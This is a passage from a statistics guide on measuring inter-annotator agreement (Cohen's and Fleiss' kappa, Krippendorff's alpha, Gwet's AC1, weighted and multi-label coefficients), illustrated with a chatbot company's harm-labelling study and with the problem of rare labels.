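If annotators do behave this way, the right coefficient depends on how they guess. If they toss a coin when they don't know the answer, S is correct, and A and B knew 40 answers, guessed on 60 and matched on 30 of the guesses. Moss proves that, when all annotators guess in the same way, S gives the share of agreement due to knowledge if their guesses are spread evenly over the labels. Pi and kappa give it if the guesses follow the true frequencies of the labels.

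In Moss's simulations, the version of S for any number of annotators generally did better than the other coefficients, even under unfavourable conditions. This is better than its reputation suggests, but unused labels are still a problem. S is based on the assumption that annotators who guess choose evenly among all the labels, which is false if they never use eight of the ten.

Hertzberg and colleagues use a similar model to defend the result that looks paradoxical. They divide items into those on which both annotators reliably agree and those on which at least one labels at random, and estimate the proportion in the first group. They get 0.13 for the like-minded pair, the same as kappa, and 0.33 for the mismatched pair, higher than kappa's 0.26. They reason that people who lean in opposite directions on unclear items will rarely match on them by luck, so more of their matches must come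 from clear items. This depends on the model being right, and the same 60 matches could come from annotators who make mistakes in some other way.

Uebersax compares two ways annotators can make mistakes. Suppose half of the replies are harmful, and A and B each label 80% of them correctly. If both recognise the same 60 replies in every 100 and guess at random with even odds on the other 40, they will match on 80 replies on average, and kappa will be 0.60. If each instead has a 20% chance of a mistake on every reply, independently of the other, they will match on 68 on average, and kappa will be 0.36. The company therefore can't infer the quality of the labels from kappa without knowing how the annotators' mistakes are distributed across replies. Uebersax considers it unwarranted to compare kappas between different categories or procedures.

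Even the models that limit guessing to hard items require each item to have a correct label that annotators can know. Moss excludes disagreements between film reviewers for this reason. An annotator who can't decide whether a reply breaks the company's policy may well guess. But if the company asks whether a decent person would object to the reply, A and B may both be certain and still disagree. Neither is then guessing, and kappa can't be read as the share of replies whose correct label they know.

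## Calculating agreement with more annotators, ordered labels and missing labels

The table of A's and B's labels works because two annotators each gave every reply one of two labels. Most studies are more complicated. The company may use three or more annotators, some annotators may skip replies, and the labels may be a scale of harm or several kinds of harm instead of yes or no.

### Three annotators

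When three people label a reply, two may call it "harmful" and the third "not harmful", so they only partly agree. The usual measure of agreement on an item is the share of annotator pairs who gave it the same label. Three annotators form three pairs, so a two-to-one split has one agreeing pair and an agreement of 1/3.

Suppose A, B and C each label ten replies:

| Replies | Votes for "harmful" | Agreeing pairs | Agreement on each reply |
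|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 | 1 |
| 5 | 0 of 3 | 3 of 3 | 1 |
| 3 | 1 of 3 | 1 of 3 | 0.33 |

Observed agreement is the average over the ten replies, (7 × 1 + 3 × 1/3) / 10, or 0.80. Averaging the observed agreement of A with B, A with C and B with C gives the same number. (Counting only unanimous replies would give 0.70, and that figure tends to fall as the panel grows, even if the annotators are just as consistent.)

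Fleiss' kappa calculates expected agreement from the pooled labels. Nine of the 30 labels are "harmful", so two labels drawn at random from the pool match with probability 0.3² + 0.7² = 0.58. The usual formula gives (0.80 − 0.58) / (1 − 0.58), which is 0.524.

Moons and Vandervieren (2025), in *Measuring agreement among several raters classifying subjects*, give the lowest possible value as −1 / (number of annotators − 1), so three annotators can't score below −0.5. This is because three people can't all disagree with one another when there are only two labels.

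### Krippendorff's alpha and small samples

Krippendorff's alpha uses disagreement instead of agreement:

alpha = 1 − observed disagreement / expected disagreement

In the example, observed disagreement is 1 − 0.80 = 0.20. Alpha is 0.540, because it uses an expected disagreement of 0.434, slightly higher than 1 − 0.58 = 0.42. With an expected disagreement of 0.42, alpha would also be 0.524, because the two formulas are rearrangements of each other.

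The difference comes from how each coefficient draws labels from the pool of 30. Fleiss' kappa puts the first label back before drawing the second, so it may draw the same label twice, and a label always matches itself. Alpha doesn't put it back. There are 435 ways to pick two different labels from 30, and 9 × 21 = 189 of them pair a "harmful" with a "not harmful", so the probability that the two labels differ is 189/435 = 0.434. Not putting the first label back is more consistent with observed agreement, which never compares an annotator's label with itself.

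When every annotator labels every item and the labels are unordered, the correction is simple:

alpha = Fleiss' kappa + (1 − Fleiss' kappa) / total number of labels

It adds 0.016 with 30 labels, but with 1,000 replies in the same proportions, the two coefficients would be 0.5238 and 0.5240. The choice between them hardly matters in larger studies, and in small pilots both figures are too uncertain for a difference of 0.016 to mean much.

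### What the two coefficients generalise

Fleiss' kappa generalises Scott's pi to more than two annotators, because it pools everybody's labels. Many guides instead describe it as an extension of Cohen's kappa. The confusion began with Joseph Fleiss's original paper, *Measuring nominal scale agreement among many raters*, which presented it as a generalisation of kappa. For A and B's 100 replies in the previous section, Fleiss' kappa would be 0.341, the same as pi, while Cohen's kappa is 0.348.

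Cohen's kappa also has a true generalisation to more than two annotators, which Artstein and Poesio credit to Davies and Fleiss (1982). It uses each annotator's own label frequencies, so its value depends on who cast which vote. In the ten-reply example, if A cast all three lone "harmful" votes, expected agreement would be 0.56 and the coefficient 0.545. If each annotator cast one, the coefficient would be 0.524. Fleiss' kappa is 0.524 in both cases.

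Guides also make a mistake about alpha. When two annotators use unordered labels and no labels are missing, alpha approximates Scott's pi, but the 2026 survey by James calls it mathematically equivalent to Cohen's kappa. For the extreme pair, where one annotator says "yes" to 90 of 100 items and the other to 10, alpha is −0.63 and pi is −0.64, while Cohen's kappa is 0. A team that took alpha for Cohen's kappa would expect it to show only chance-level agreement here, but alpha counts the annotators' opposite leanings as serious disagreement.

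### Missing labels

Fleiss' kappa needs the same number of labels for every item, although different people may supply them, while Krippendorff's alpha allows the number to vary. Krippendorff (2011), in *Computing Krippendorff's Alpha-Reliability*, explains the method with four annotators and twelve items, where 7 of the 48 possible labels are missing. One item has a single label, which can't be compared with another, so Krippendorff drops it from both observed and expected disagreement, leaving 40 labels.

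Items with more labels produce more pairs: four annotators form six pairs, while two form only one. Alpha keeps these items from dominating by giving each label equal weight. For each item with at least two labels, the calculation multiplies the share of disagreeing pairs by the number of labels. It then adds up the results and divides by the total number of labels on those items.

Suppose C never labelled two of the ten replies, one that was unanimously "not harmful" and one that A labelled "harmful" and B "not harmful". The two split replies with all three labels each contribute 3 × 2/3 = 2. The split reply that C missed contributes 2 × 1 = 2. Observed disagreement is 6/28, or 0.214. The pool now has 9 "harmful" and 19 "not harmful" labels, so expected disagreement is 0.452, and alpha is 0.526.

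This flexibility is useful when the number of annotators varies. *PRAIB* (2026), a benchmark of AI-assisted peer review, uses alpha because papers have different numbers of reviewers. But alpha doesn't account for why labels are missing. If the company's annotators skip the replies they find hardest, alpha will be too high, because it measures agreement on the easier ones.

### Ordered labels and distances

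So far every disagreement has counted equally. But if annotators rate harm from 1 to 5, ratings of 4 and 5 disagree less than ratings of 1 and 5.

Alpha can handle this because it can be calculated from the distances between pairs of labels. Artstein and Poesio derive it from the variance of numerical scores. If annotators agree well, the scores for any one reply vary little compared with all the scores in the study, so subtracting the ratio of the two variances from 1 gives a measure of agreement. The variance of a set of numbers is half the average squared difference between pairs of them, so the ratio can be calculated from pairs of labels without taking an average score. One can then replace squared difference with any other distance, including one for labels that aren't numbers.

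Krippendorff gives a distance for each type of label:

| Type of label | Distance between labels c and k |
|---|---|
| Unordered | 0 if they are the same, 1 if they differ |
| Ordered | (uses of all labels from c to k, minus half the uses of c and of k)² |
| Interval (equal steps) | (c − k)² |

Observed disagreement is then the average distance between labels of the same item, and expected disagreement is the average distance between any two labels in the pool.

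The ordered distance is the least obvious. In Krippendorff's example, annotators use labels 1 through 5 a total of 9, 13, 10, 5 and 3 times, respectively. The distance between 1 and 2 is (9 + 13 − 4.5 − 6.5)² = 121, while the distance between 4 and 5 is (5 + 3 − 2.5 − 1.5)² = 16. Under the interval distance, both are 1. The ordered distance therefore doesn't assume that the steps on the scale are equal, but it depends on how often annotators use each label, so two studies with the same scale can assign different distances to the same pair of labels.

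The same 40 labels give an alpha of 0.743 when treated as unordered, 0.815 as ordered and 0.849 as equally spaced (interval). The last two are higher because most of the disagreements are between neighbouring labels. Krippendorff also gives a distance for ratio scales, which have a true zero. With it, a disagreement between 1 and 2 counts nine times as much as one between 4 and 5, and alpha is 0.797. The company should therefore decide what its scale means before it calculates alpha. A scale from "harmless" to "very harmful" has an order, but nobody has shown that its steps are equal, so the ordered distance is the safer choice.

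### Weighted kappa

Cohen published a weighted version of kappa in 1968. Like alpha, it is 1 minus the ratio of observed to expected disagreement, with each disagreement weighted by the distance between the two labels. It handles only two annotators, though, and keeps Cohen's model of chance.

Artstein and Poesio illustrate it with two people sorting remarks into three types, one of which lies between the other two. Here are their counts with the chatbot's labels:

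| | B: not harmful | B: borderline | B: harmful | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **A: not harmful** | 46 | 0 | 0 | 46 |
| **A: borderline** | 0 | 10 | 0 | 10 |
| **A: harmful** | 6 | 6 | 32 | 44 |
| **Total** | 52 | 16 | 32 | 100 |

The annotators disagree on 12 replies, and ordinary kappa is 0.801. If "borderline" is halfway between the other two labels, the six disagreements that involve it count 0.5 each and the other six count 1 each, so observed disagreement is 9/100, or 0.09. Expected disagreement under the same weights is 0.49, and weighted kappa is 1 − 0.09/0.49, or 0.816. Alpha with these distances is also 0.816.

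Those weights are one choice among many, and the answer changes with them:

| How far "borderline" is from the other labels | Kappa |
|---|---|
| As far as they are from each other (unweighted) | 0.801 |
| Half as far (linear weights) | 0.816 |
| A quarter as far (quadratic weights) | 0.827 |
| No distance from "harmful", full distance from "not harmful" | 0.880 |
| No distance from "not harmful", full distance from "harmful" | 0.749 |

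The last two rows amount to merging "borderline" with one of its neighbours, and each corresponds to a real decision. If the company sends both borderline and harmful replies to a human reviewer, confusing those two labels doesn't change what happens to the reply, so the relevant figure is 0.880. If it blocks only harmful replies, the relevant figure is 0.749.

Linear weights make the penalty for a disagreement proportional to the number of steps between the labels, and quadratic weights make it proportional to the square of that number. Weighting can have a much larger effect than in this example. *A comprehensive guide to study the agreement and reliability* calculates kappa for two experts who rated the same cases as 0.55 without weights, 0.66 with linear weights and 0.77 with quadratic weights. Quadratic weights usually give the highest kappa because most disagreements are between labels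 one step apart, and squaring makes the penalty for those small compared with the penalty for the largest possible disagreement.

For this reason, *The impact of grey zones on the accuracy of agreement measures* warns against judging all weighted kappas on the same scale of "good" and "poor". It also cites a recommendation to use linear weights if only one figure is reported. *Kappa statistic considerations in evaluating inter-rater reliability between two raters* recommends reporting kappa with both linear and quadratic weights. This takes little extra work and makes it harder to pick the more flattering figure, but a team that knows how serious each kind of mistake is would do better to choose weights to match.

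With more than two annotators, researchers often calculate weighted kappa for each pair and average the results. In *SHOE* (2026), five annotators gave scores from 0 to 4. The average quadratic weighted kappa was 0.590, and alpha for ordered labels was 0.566. The two coefficients use different distances between scores and different models of chance agreement, so the gap between them is not evidence about the annotators.

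### Several labels on one reply

A reply could give dangerous medical advice and also insult a religious group, so the company may let annotators tick several kinds of harm. In *Multi-Label Agreement*, Menzner and Leidner (2026) turn each kind of harm into a yes-or-no question. Two annotators' agreement on a reply is the share of those questions they answer the same way. If there are ten kinds of harm, and A ticks "medical" and "insult" while B ticks only "medical", they agree on nine of the ten questions.

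Expected agreement is calculated for each label from its pooled frequency, as in Fleiss' kappa, and then averaged over all the labels. Menzner and Leidner show that the resulting coefficient is a weighted average of Fleiss-type coefficients, one for each label. A label's weight is 2p(1 − p), where p is the share of times annotators ticked it. Labels that annotators tick about half the time therefore get the most weight, and labels that nobody ticks get none. Apart from the small-sample correction, the coefficient equals alpha with the share of mismatched answers as its distance.

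In their worked example, three annotators look for 31 types of bias in four news sentences. Observed agreement is 0.914, but expected agreement is 0.888, so the coefficient is only 0.232. Fixing expected agreement at 0.5, as Bennett's S does for two labels, gives 0.828 for the same labels. Gwet's AC1, which models chance differently, gives 0.903.

Annotators never used 20 of the 31 types. Removing those 20 lowers observed agreement to 0.758, the fixed-chance figure to 0.515 and AC1 to 0.646, but leaves the pooled coefficient at 0.232. Unused labels therefore raise both AC1 and S. Four sentences are far too few to judge the annotators, but they show that the choice of coefficient can affect the result more than the annotators' choices do.

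All of these figures treat a box that both annotators leave empty as agreement. Whether that is sensible depends on the task. Menzner and Leidner compare engineers working through a checklist of aircraft defects, where an empty box is a real finding, with people deciding which animals they see in an ambiguous drawing. Everybody would agree that the drawing contains no elephant, so adding more absent animals to the list would raise observed agreement for no good reason.

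One alternative is to compare only the ticked labels. The Jaccard index divides the number of labels both annotators ticked by the number at least one ticked, which gives 1/2 for A and B above. A variant called MASI also applies a penalty when the two sets differ, and a larger one when neither set contains the other. Alpha can use a distance based on either. But the Jaccard index is undefined when both annotators tick nothing, as they would for most of the chatbot's replies. The company would have to count these replies as perfect agreement or leave them out, and that choice could change the result greatly.

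Moons and Vandervieren reach the same pooled formula as Menzner and Leidner by generalising Fleiss' kappa, and they prove that it reduces to Fleiss' kappa when each annotator must choose exactly one label. Their version can also give some labels more weight, allow for different numbers of annotators and handle labels that depend on others. For example, if annotators can tick "gives a method" only after ticking "self-harm", the calculation of agreement on "gives a method" includes only the annotators who had that option. Menzner and Leidner give simple formulas that assume every annotator considered every label, and they warn against filling gaps with zeros, because a zero records a decision that the annotator never made.

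Moons and Vandervieren tested their coefficient on data from three teachers who marked six students' exam answers by ticking feedback items. Their coefficient was 0.692, compared with 0.602 for a method based on overlap and 0.379 for one based on correlations. Two of the teachers ticked nothing for one student. The overlap method couldn't count this as agreement, and the correlation method treated it as almost no agreement.

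A label that every annotator ticks on every item contributes nothing to their coefficient, just like a label that nobody uses. In one example, four annotators all tick two labels on every item and split evenly over a third, and they score −0.333. Moons and Vandervieren suggest setting expected agreement to zero for labels that everyone always ticks, which raises the score to 0.733. That seems justified only if the annotators could plausibly have left the box empty.

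### Marked passages and numerical scores

When annotators highlight the harmful passages in a reply, they choose where each passage begins and ends, so there is no fixed list of items to compare. James describes a common solution, pairwise F1, which treats one annotator's passages as predictions and the other's as the answers. F1 is twice the number of matching passages divided by the sum of the two annotators' passage counts. If A marks 8 passages, B marks 12, and 6 are identical, F1 is 12/20, or 0.6. Swapping the annotators doesn't change the result, so neither has to be treated as correct. But F1 doesn't correct for chance, and under exact matching a highlight that is one word longer than the other annotator's counts as a complete miss. Gamma penalizes small mismatches less. It finds the best alignment between the annotators' passages, measures differences in both position and label, and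 corrects for chance, but it takes much more computation. Krippendorff has also developed versions of alpha for marked passages, and the University of Pennsylvania's *Krippendorff's Alpha Reliability* page offers software for them.

For numerical scores, such as harm from 0 to 100, the usual measure is the intraclass correlation, the share of the variance in scores that comes from real differences between items. James lists six versions, which differ in whether the annotators are a sample from a larger group, whether a constant offset between them counts as disagreement, and whether the figure describes one annotator's score or the panel's average. Suppose A scores three replies 2, 5 and 8, and B scores them 4, 7 and 10. The version that measures consistency is 1, as is an ordinary correlation, because B's scores are always two points higher. The version that measures absolute agreement is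 0.82. The company needs the absolute agreement version if it plans to act on every score above a fixed threshold. The intraclass correlation is closely related to the coefficients for labels, and Banerjee et al. (1999) point out in *Beyond kappa* that its one-way version for yes-or-no labels is algebraically the same as Scott's pi.

For each type of data, the table gives a starting point for finding out whether other annotators would assign similar labels.

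| Data | Coefficient | Main choice or limit |
|---|---|---|
| Unordered labels, two annotators | Scott's pi | Cohen's kappa if these two particular annotators matter |
| Unordered labels, three or more annotators | Fleiss' kappa or alpha | Fleiss' kappa needs equal numbers of labels per item |
| Some labels missing | Krippendorff's alpha | Check why they are missing |
| Ordered labels | Alpha for ordered labels, or weighted kappa for two annotators | Distances or weights |
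| Several labels per item | Pooled multi-label coefficient, or alpha with a distance between sets | Whether shared empty boxes count as agreement |
| Marked passages | Pairwise F1 or gamma | How exactly the boundaries must match |
| Numerical scores | Intraclass correlation, or alpha for interval labels | Whether a constant offset counts as disagreement |

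## Measuring agreement when one label is rare

Most of the chatbot's replies are harmless, so the label "harmful" will be rare in ordinary traffic. Agreement coefficients that are nearly equal when both labels are common differ widely when one is rare, and statisticians have disagreed for more than thirty years about which to trust.

### Three tables with 90% agreement

Suppose annotators A and B label 100 replies in each of three studies. In every study, they agree on 90 replies, A alone marks five as harmful, and B alone marks another five. The studies differ only in how many of the 90 agreed replies are labeled "harmful".

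| | Balanced table | Rare-label table | Unmatched table |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both "harmful" | 45 | 2 | 0 |
| Only A "harmful" | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Only B "harmful" | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Neither | 45 | 88 | 90 |
| Observed agreement | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Expected agreement (kappa) | 0.500 | 0.870 | 0.905 |
| Cohen's kappa | 0.80 | 0.23 | −0.05 |
| Gwet's AC1 | 0.80 | 0.89 | 0.89 |
| PABAK | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
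| Positive agreement | 0.90 | 0.29 | 0 |
| Negative agreement | 0.90 | 0.95 | 0.95 |

Positive agreement measures agreement on the label of interest. It is twice the number of replies that both annotators marked harmful, divided by the total number of "harmful" labels they gave. In the rare-label table, each annotator marked seven replies harmful and they agreed on two of them, so positive agreement is 4/14, or 0.29. Negative agreement is the same calculation for "not harmful", which gives 176/186, or 0.95.

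Kappa falls because expected agreement rises. In the balanced table, random labelling would produce 50 matches, and the annotators got 40 of the 50 further matches available. In the rare-label table, random labelling would produce 87 matches, nearly all of them on "not harmful", and the annotators got three of the 13 further matches available. In the unmatched table, random labelling would produce 90.5 matches, so the annotators' 90 is slightly worse than chance. Low kappa despite high agreement is the first of Feinstein and Cicchetti's two paradoxes.

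If one annotator never uses the rare label, kappa is 0 no matter how often the two agree. Suppose A marks ten of 100 replies harmful and B marks none. They agree on 90 replies, which is also the number expected by chance. *Move Fast and Mend Things* (2026), a study of AI harms that people discuss on social media, reports a kappa of 0.000 for subsets of its data in which one of the two annotators gave every item the common label.

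### The arithmetic of AC1 and PABAK

AC1 and PABAK keep the usual chance-correction formula and change only the expected agreement. PABAK (prevalence-adjusted and bias-adjusted kappa) sets this to 0.5, so the formula reduces to twice the observed agreement minus one. With two labels, this is the same as Bennett's S.

The adjustment in PABAK's name amounts to averaging counts. Replacing the two agreement counts in the rare-label table (2 and 88) with their average, 45, and doing the same for the two disagreement counts gives the balanced table, whose kappa is 0.80. PABAK is therefore the kappa the annotators would have had if they had agreed just as often but used both labels equally. We can't tell from the labels whether they would have agreed just as often on replies that led them to use both labels equally.

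The statistician Kilem Gwet, who proposed AC1 in 2001, assumed that annotators guess only when unsure. *A comparison of Cohen's Kappa and Gwet's AC1* (Wongpakaran et al., 2013), which Gwet co-wrote, gives the example of an item that does not fit the rating instructions. With two labels, a guess matches the other annotator's label half the time, so expected agreement is half the share of replies on which somebody guesses.

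Nobody can observe that share, so Gwet estimates it from the mix of labels. If q is the share of all labels that are "harmful", the estimate is 4q(1 − q), which is 1 when the labels split evenly and 0 when they are all the same. AC1's expected agreement is half of that, 2q(1 − q). In the rare-label table, q is 0.07 and expected agreement is 0.13. AC1 is therefore (0.90 − 0.13) / (1 − 0.13), or 0.89.

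In these tables, kappa's expected agreement is 1 − 2q(1 − q) and AC1's is 2q(1 − q), so AC1's expected agreement equals kappa's expected disagreement. Both coefficients equal one minus observed disagreement divided by expected disagreement. For the rare-label table, that is 1 − 0.10/0.13 for kappa and 1 − 0.10/0.87 for AC1. The two coefficients are equal when the labels split evenly. If observed disagreement stays the same as one label becomes rarer, kappa falls and AC1 rises.

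The estimate of guessing is the weak step because it depends on how common the labels are, not on how difficult the replies are. It works well for the unmatched table, where it implies guesses on 19 replies. Those guesses would produce about ten disagreements, as observed. For the balanced table, it implies that at least one annotator guessed on every reply. A and B would then have matched on about 50 of the 100 replies, but they matched on 90.

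*High Agreement and High Prevalence* (Zec, Soriani and colleagues, 2017) gives the formula for any number of labels. The formula adds up π(1 − π) over the labels, where π is each label's share of all the labels assigned, and divides the sum by the number of labels minus one. The result cannot exceed one divided by the number of labels, so it is at most 0.5 for two labels and 0.1 for ten. This is why the unused types of bias in Menzner and Leidner's example raised AC1.

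### The same annotators, different traffic

Kappa can fall even when the annotators have not changed. Suppose every reply has a correct label, and each annotator marks 90% of the harmful replies as harmful (their sensitivity) and 95% of the harmless ones as not harmful (their specificity). Suppose also that the annotators make their mistakes independently.

Let p be the true share of harmful replies. Each annotator then marks a share q = p × 0.90 + (1 − p) × 0.05 harmful. Two annotators labelling at random would both choose "harmful" on a share q² of replies. Real annotators do so more often, because both respond to the same reply, and the excess is p(1 − p)(Se + Sp − 1)², where Se is sensitivity and Sp is specificity. Dividing the excess by its largest possible value gives kappa:

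kappa = p(1 − p)(Se + Sp − 1)² / (q(1 − q))

| Truly harmful | Marked harmful by each annotator | Observed agreement | Kappa | AC1 | Positive agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 47.5% | 0.86 | 0.72 | 0.73 | 0.86 |
| 10% | 13.5% | 0.90 | 0.56 | 0.86 | 0.62 |
| 1% | 5.9% | 0.90 | 0.13 | 0.89 | 0.18 |

Observed agreement rises a little as kappa falls sharply. AC1 also rises, although the annotators are as skilled in the last row as in the first. Shankar and Bangdiwala (2014), in *Observer agreement paradoxes in 2x2 tables*, plotted several coefficients against prevalence. All of them changed with prevalence, even for annotators with 95% sensitivity and specificity, though AC1 changed less than kappa near the extremes.

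The fall in kappa also reflects a practical problem for the company, because "harmful" labels are far less trustworthy when harm is rare. Of 1,000 replies at 1% prevalence, ten are harmful. If an annotator catches nine of them and also flags about 50 harmless ones, roughly 85% of the flags are false alarms. At 50% prevalence, an equally good annotator's flags would include only about 5% false alarms. Kappa depends on both the annotators and the replies, so a low value alone does not mean that the company should replace its annotators.

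Real mistakes are rarely independent, since a confusing reply may mislead both people. Correlated mistakes would change the exact values in the table and could change the size of the drop.

### Enriched samples

At 1% prevalence, 100 replies from live traffic will include about one harmful reply, so the company may enrich its sample with replies that look suspicious, a form of the stratified sampling that Krippendorff suggests. But enriching the sample changes the prevalence, and therefore kappa. In the example above, annotators who reach a kappa of 0.72 on a sample in which half the replies are harmful would reach only 0.13 on live traffic.

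If the company knows how it drew the sample, it can correct for this by weighting. Suppose an automatic filter flags 5% of replies, and the company double-labels 200 flagged and 200 unflagged ones:

| | 200 flagged replies | 200 unflagged replies |
|---|---|---|
| Both "harmful" | 80 | 0 |
| Annotators disagree | 20 | 8 |
| Neither | 100 | 192 |

If A and B each account for half of the disagreements, kappa for all 400 replies is 0.81. But flagged replies make up half of the sample and only 5% of the traffic. Weighting each unflagged reply 19 times as heavily as a flagged one restores the real proportions. This lowers kappa to 0.46 and positive agreement from 0.85 to 0.48.

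The weighted figures depend heavily on a few replies. The eight disagreements among unflagged replies make up 88% of the weighted disagreement, and with four instead of eight, the weighted kappa would have been 0.61. A company that wants a precise estimate for live traffic therefore has to double-label many unflagged replies.

The right agreement figure depends on how the company uses the labels. If it trains a classifier on the enriched sample, the agreement on that sample describes the training labels. If it wants to publish the share of live replies that are harmful, it needs the weighted figure. Quoting 0.81 from the enriched sample beside a harm rate from live traffic can mislead readers about how well annotators agree on live replies.

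### Whether a low kappa is an artefact

Artstein and Poesio think the low kappa is justified because reliability includes being able to tell the categories apart. When one category is very common, annotators can agree often and be right often without being able to do this. In their earlier example, annotators pick the common category at random 95% of the time. If 95% of the items truly belong to that category, these annotators would be right on 95% of the items they both put in it. Artstein and Poesio think the real test is whether the annotators agree on the rare category.

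They also show that kappa comes close to measuring this. Take two annotators who use the rare label equally often. Let δ be the share of items to which both give it, and ε the share to which only A does, which is also the share to which only B does. Then:

kappa = δ / (δ + ε) − ε / (1 − (δ + ε))

The first fraction is the share of A's "harmful" labels that B also gave, which equals positive agreement. The second equals one minus negative agreement and is small when the label is rare. Kappa is the first fraction minus the second, so for such annotators it equals positive agreement plus negative agreement, minus one. In the rare-label table the two fractions are 0.286 and 0.054, which gives a kappa of 0.23.

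If A and B had agreed on one more of the replies in the rare-label table, kappa would have risen from 0.23 to 0.26 if both had called it "not harmful", and to 0.35 if both had called it "harmful".

Gwet attributes the problem to kappa's expected agreement, which can take any value from 0 to 1 depending on how often the annotators use each label. Gwet thinks it should never exceed 0.5. The argument has some force, because an expected agreement of 0.87 is calculated as if A and B had labelled every reply at random, when they may have found most of the 88 harmless replies obvious.

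Wongpakaran and colleagues compared kappa and AC1 on diagnoses of personality disorders. Pairs of clinicians interviewed 67 patients, and the researchers analysed four pairs, each of which saw between eight and 19 patients. The clinicians diagnosed most of the disorders rarely or never. AC1 ranged from 0.75 to 1 and kappa from 0 to 1, and the researchers concluded that AC1 is better.

Its data also contain four real examples of the unmatched table. In one, two clinicians assessed ten patients for dependent personality disorder. One diagnosed a single patient and the other diagnosed nobody. Agreement was 90%, kappa was 0 and AC1 was 0.89. A patient reading that last figure would think the clinicians could reliably recognise the disorder, but the only diagnosis either of them made was in dispute. (With ten patients, a kappa of 0 is hardly evidence that they couldn't recognise it, either.)

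The unmatched table has at least two very different explanations. Perhaps all 100 replies were harmless and each annotator raised five false alarms. Then each was right 95% of the time, and AC1's 0.89 is a fair description. Or perhaps ten replies were harmful and each annotator caught a different five. Then each missed half of the harm, and 0.89 is badly misleading. AC1 and kappa are the same in both cases. The labels give no evidence that the company's annotators recognise the same harmful replies, which is apparent from kappa but not from AC1.

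Shankar and Bangdiwala examined the same counts with the labels swapped, and treated kappa's −0.05 as a defect. They recommend Bangdiwala's statistic B, which is the sum of the squared agreement counts for each label, divided by the sum, over the labels, of one annotator's total times the other's. For the unmatched table, B is 8,100/9,050, or 0.895. Squaring gives the 90 shared "not harmful" labels so much weight that B, like AC1, is high even though the annotators never agreed that an item was harmful.

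Zec and colleagues go furthest, suggesting that AC1 might always be appropriate, but one of their own examples gives a reason for caution. Three evaluators classified the design of 57 clinical trials and mostly chose "parallel" because, according to the paper, they lacked the expertise to distinguish the rarer designs from it. Annotators who choose the common label when they can't tell the labels apart will often agree, which will give them a high AC1. The chatbot's annotators could do the same with "not harmful".

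There is better evidence for the narrower claim that AC1 is steadier. Menzner and Leidner cite 2022 simulations with many annotators and two labels, in which AC1 often varied less from sample to sample than several versions of kappa. But a steady estimate is only useful if it estimates the right thing. They also cite Vach and Gerke (2023), who object that replacing kappa with AC1 changes the underlying model rather than repairing the same measure. For similar reasons, *Some common statistical methods for assessing rater agreement in radiological studies* warns that kappa and AC1 values can't be compared, and that the verbal grades researchers attach to kappa are inappropriate for AC1. Wongpakaran and colleagues had applied those grades to both.

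For the chatbot company, Artstein and Poesio have the stronger argument, because the company is paying people to find harmful replies. If it instead wanted to know how often two annotators would give a typical reply the same label, the high figure would be the relevant one, and plain observed agreement would already provide it.

### An experiment with known answers

Most of this dispute rests on invented tables, algebra and simulation. *Interrater reliability estimators tested against true interrater reliabilities* (Zhao, Feng and colleagues, 2022) instead used human judgments with known correct answers. More than 300 people judged the lengths of bars on a screen. The researchers chose the lengths so that anyone who had to guess would in practice be choosing between the two longest bars.

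This let them work out how much agreement came from chance. Two people who both guess between two bars are as likely to match on the wrong one as on the right one, so doubling the number of wrong matches gives the number of chance matches. If two people match on 70 of 100 judgments and five of those matches are wrong, ten matches are due to chance. The other 60 matches, as a share of all 100 judgments, give what Zhao and colleagues call true reliability, which is 60% here.

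The researchers collected 9,950 pairs of judgments and drew from them to build 384 sessions of 100 pairs each. The sessions varied in the number of possible answers (two to eight), in difficulty (the two longest bars differed by one to eight pixels) and in how evenly the correct answers were spread (from 50–50 to 99–1). For each coefficient, they calculated how much of the variation in true reliability it explained.

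| | Variance explained | Average over all sessions | Average in 99–1 sessions |
|---|---|---|---|
| True reliability | | 0.56 | 0.56 |
| Observed agreement | 84% | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| AC1 | 72% | 0.60 | 0.62 |
| Bennett's S | 69% | 0.56 | 0.56 |
| Cohen's kappa | 31% | 0.24 | 0.04 |

Scott's pi and Krippendorff's alpha did no better than kappa. When one answer was correct 99% of the time, people were just as reliable, but kappa fell almost to zero. Kappa's estimate of chance agreement averaged 57%, but the true figure was 13%. True chance agreement depended mostly on difficulty, rising from 2% in the easiest sessions to 38% in the hardest, but none of the coefficients takes difficulty into account.

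AC1's good average was partly luck. It was too low with two possible answers (0.47 against a true 0.54) and too high with eight (0.66 against 0.58). Zhao and colleagues attribute this to mistaken assumptions that partly cancelled out. A study with two labels, like the chatbot company's, would not benefit from that cancellation, although AC1 was still much closer to the truth than kappa, which averaged 0.23.

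These results are a serious problem for anyone who reads kappa as the share of labels that are sound. They are less of a problem for Artstein and Poesio, because the experiment uses a different definition of reliability from theirs. It defines true reliability as observed agreement minus chance matches, so observed agreement was always likely to predict it well. This definition also counts every judgment equally, so in a 99–1 session the pair could get the one rare item wrong and lose only one point in 100. Artstein and Poesio would say that the pair's reliability should be judged by that item.

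The people judging the bars also didn't know which answer was common. An annotator who has read 300 harmless replies in a row knows that harmful ones are rare, and may start marking doubtful replies "not harmful" without much thought. Chance agreement would then rise as the label became rarer, as it does in kappa's model. The researchers recommend a follow-up study of such expectations, and acknowledge that a visual task with two people per session doesn't represent all annotation. Their 384 sessions are also not fully independent, because filling 38,400 places from 9,950 pairs meant reusing pairs.

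The experiment offers much less guidance for ambiguous replies. Its method relies on counting cases where annotators agree on a wrong label, and there may be no such cases when the question is whether a joke is offensive. The findings apply best to tasks in which the instructions determine the answer and mistakes are slips, such as checking whether a reply gives a drug dose.

### Rare labels in AI evaluation

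Evaluators of AI systems often meet this problem, and many now avoid kappa because of it. In *Query-Document Dense Vectors for LLM Relevance Judgment Bias Analysis*, Mohtadi and Demartini (2026) compare how language models and people judge whether a document answers a search query. Only 27% of the documents in one collection and 15% in the other were relevant, and they split the documents into clusters of similar material. Kappa fell towards zero in clusters where nearly every document had the same label, so they made AC1 their main measure.

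*Code as a Weapon* (Young and Moody, 2026) gives an example of the unmatched table with five annotators instead of two. Five AI judges labeled prompts from eight collections as requests for either working code or information. In one collection of 160 prompts, all five judges chose "code" for 100 prompts, and four of the five chose it for the other 60. Observed agreement was 0.85, but Fleiss' kappa was −0.081.

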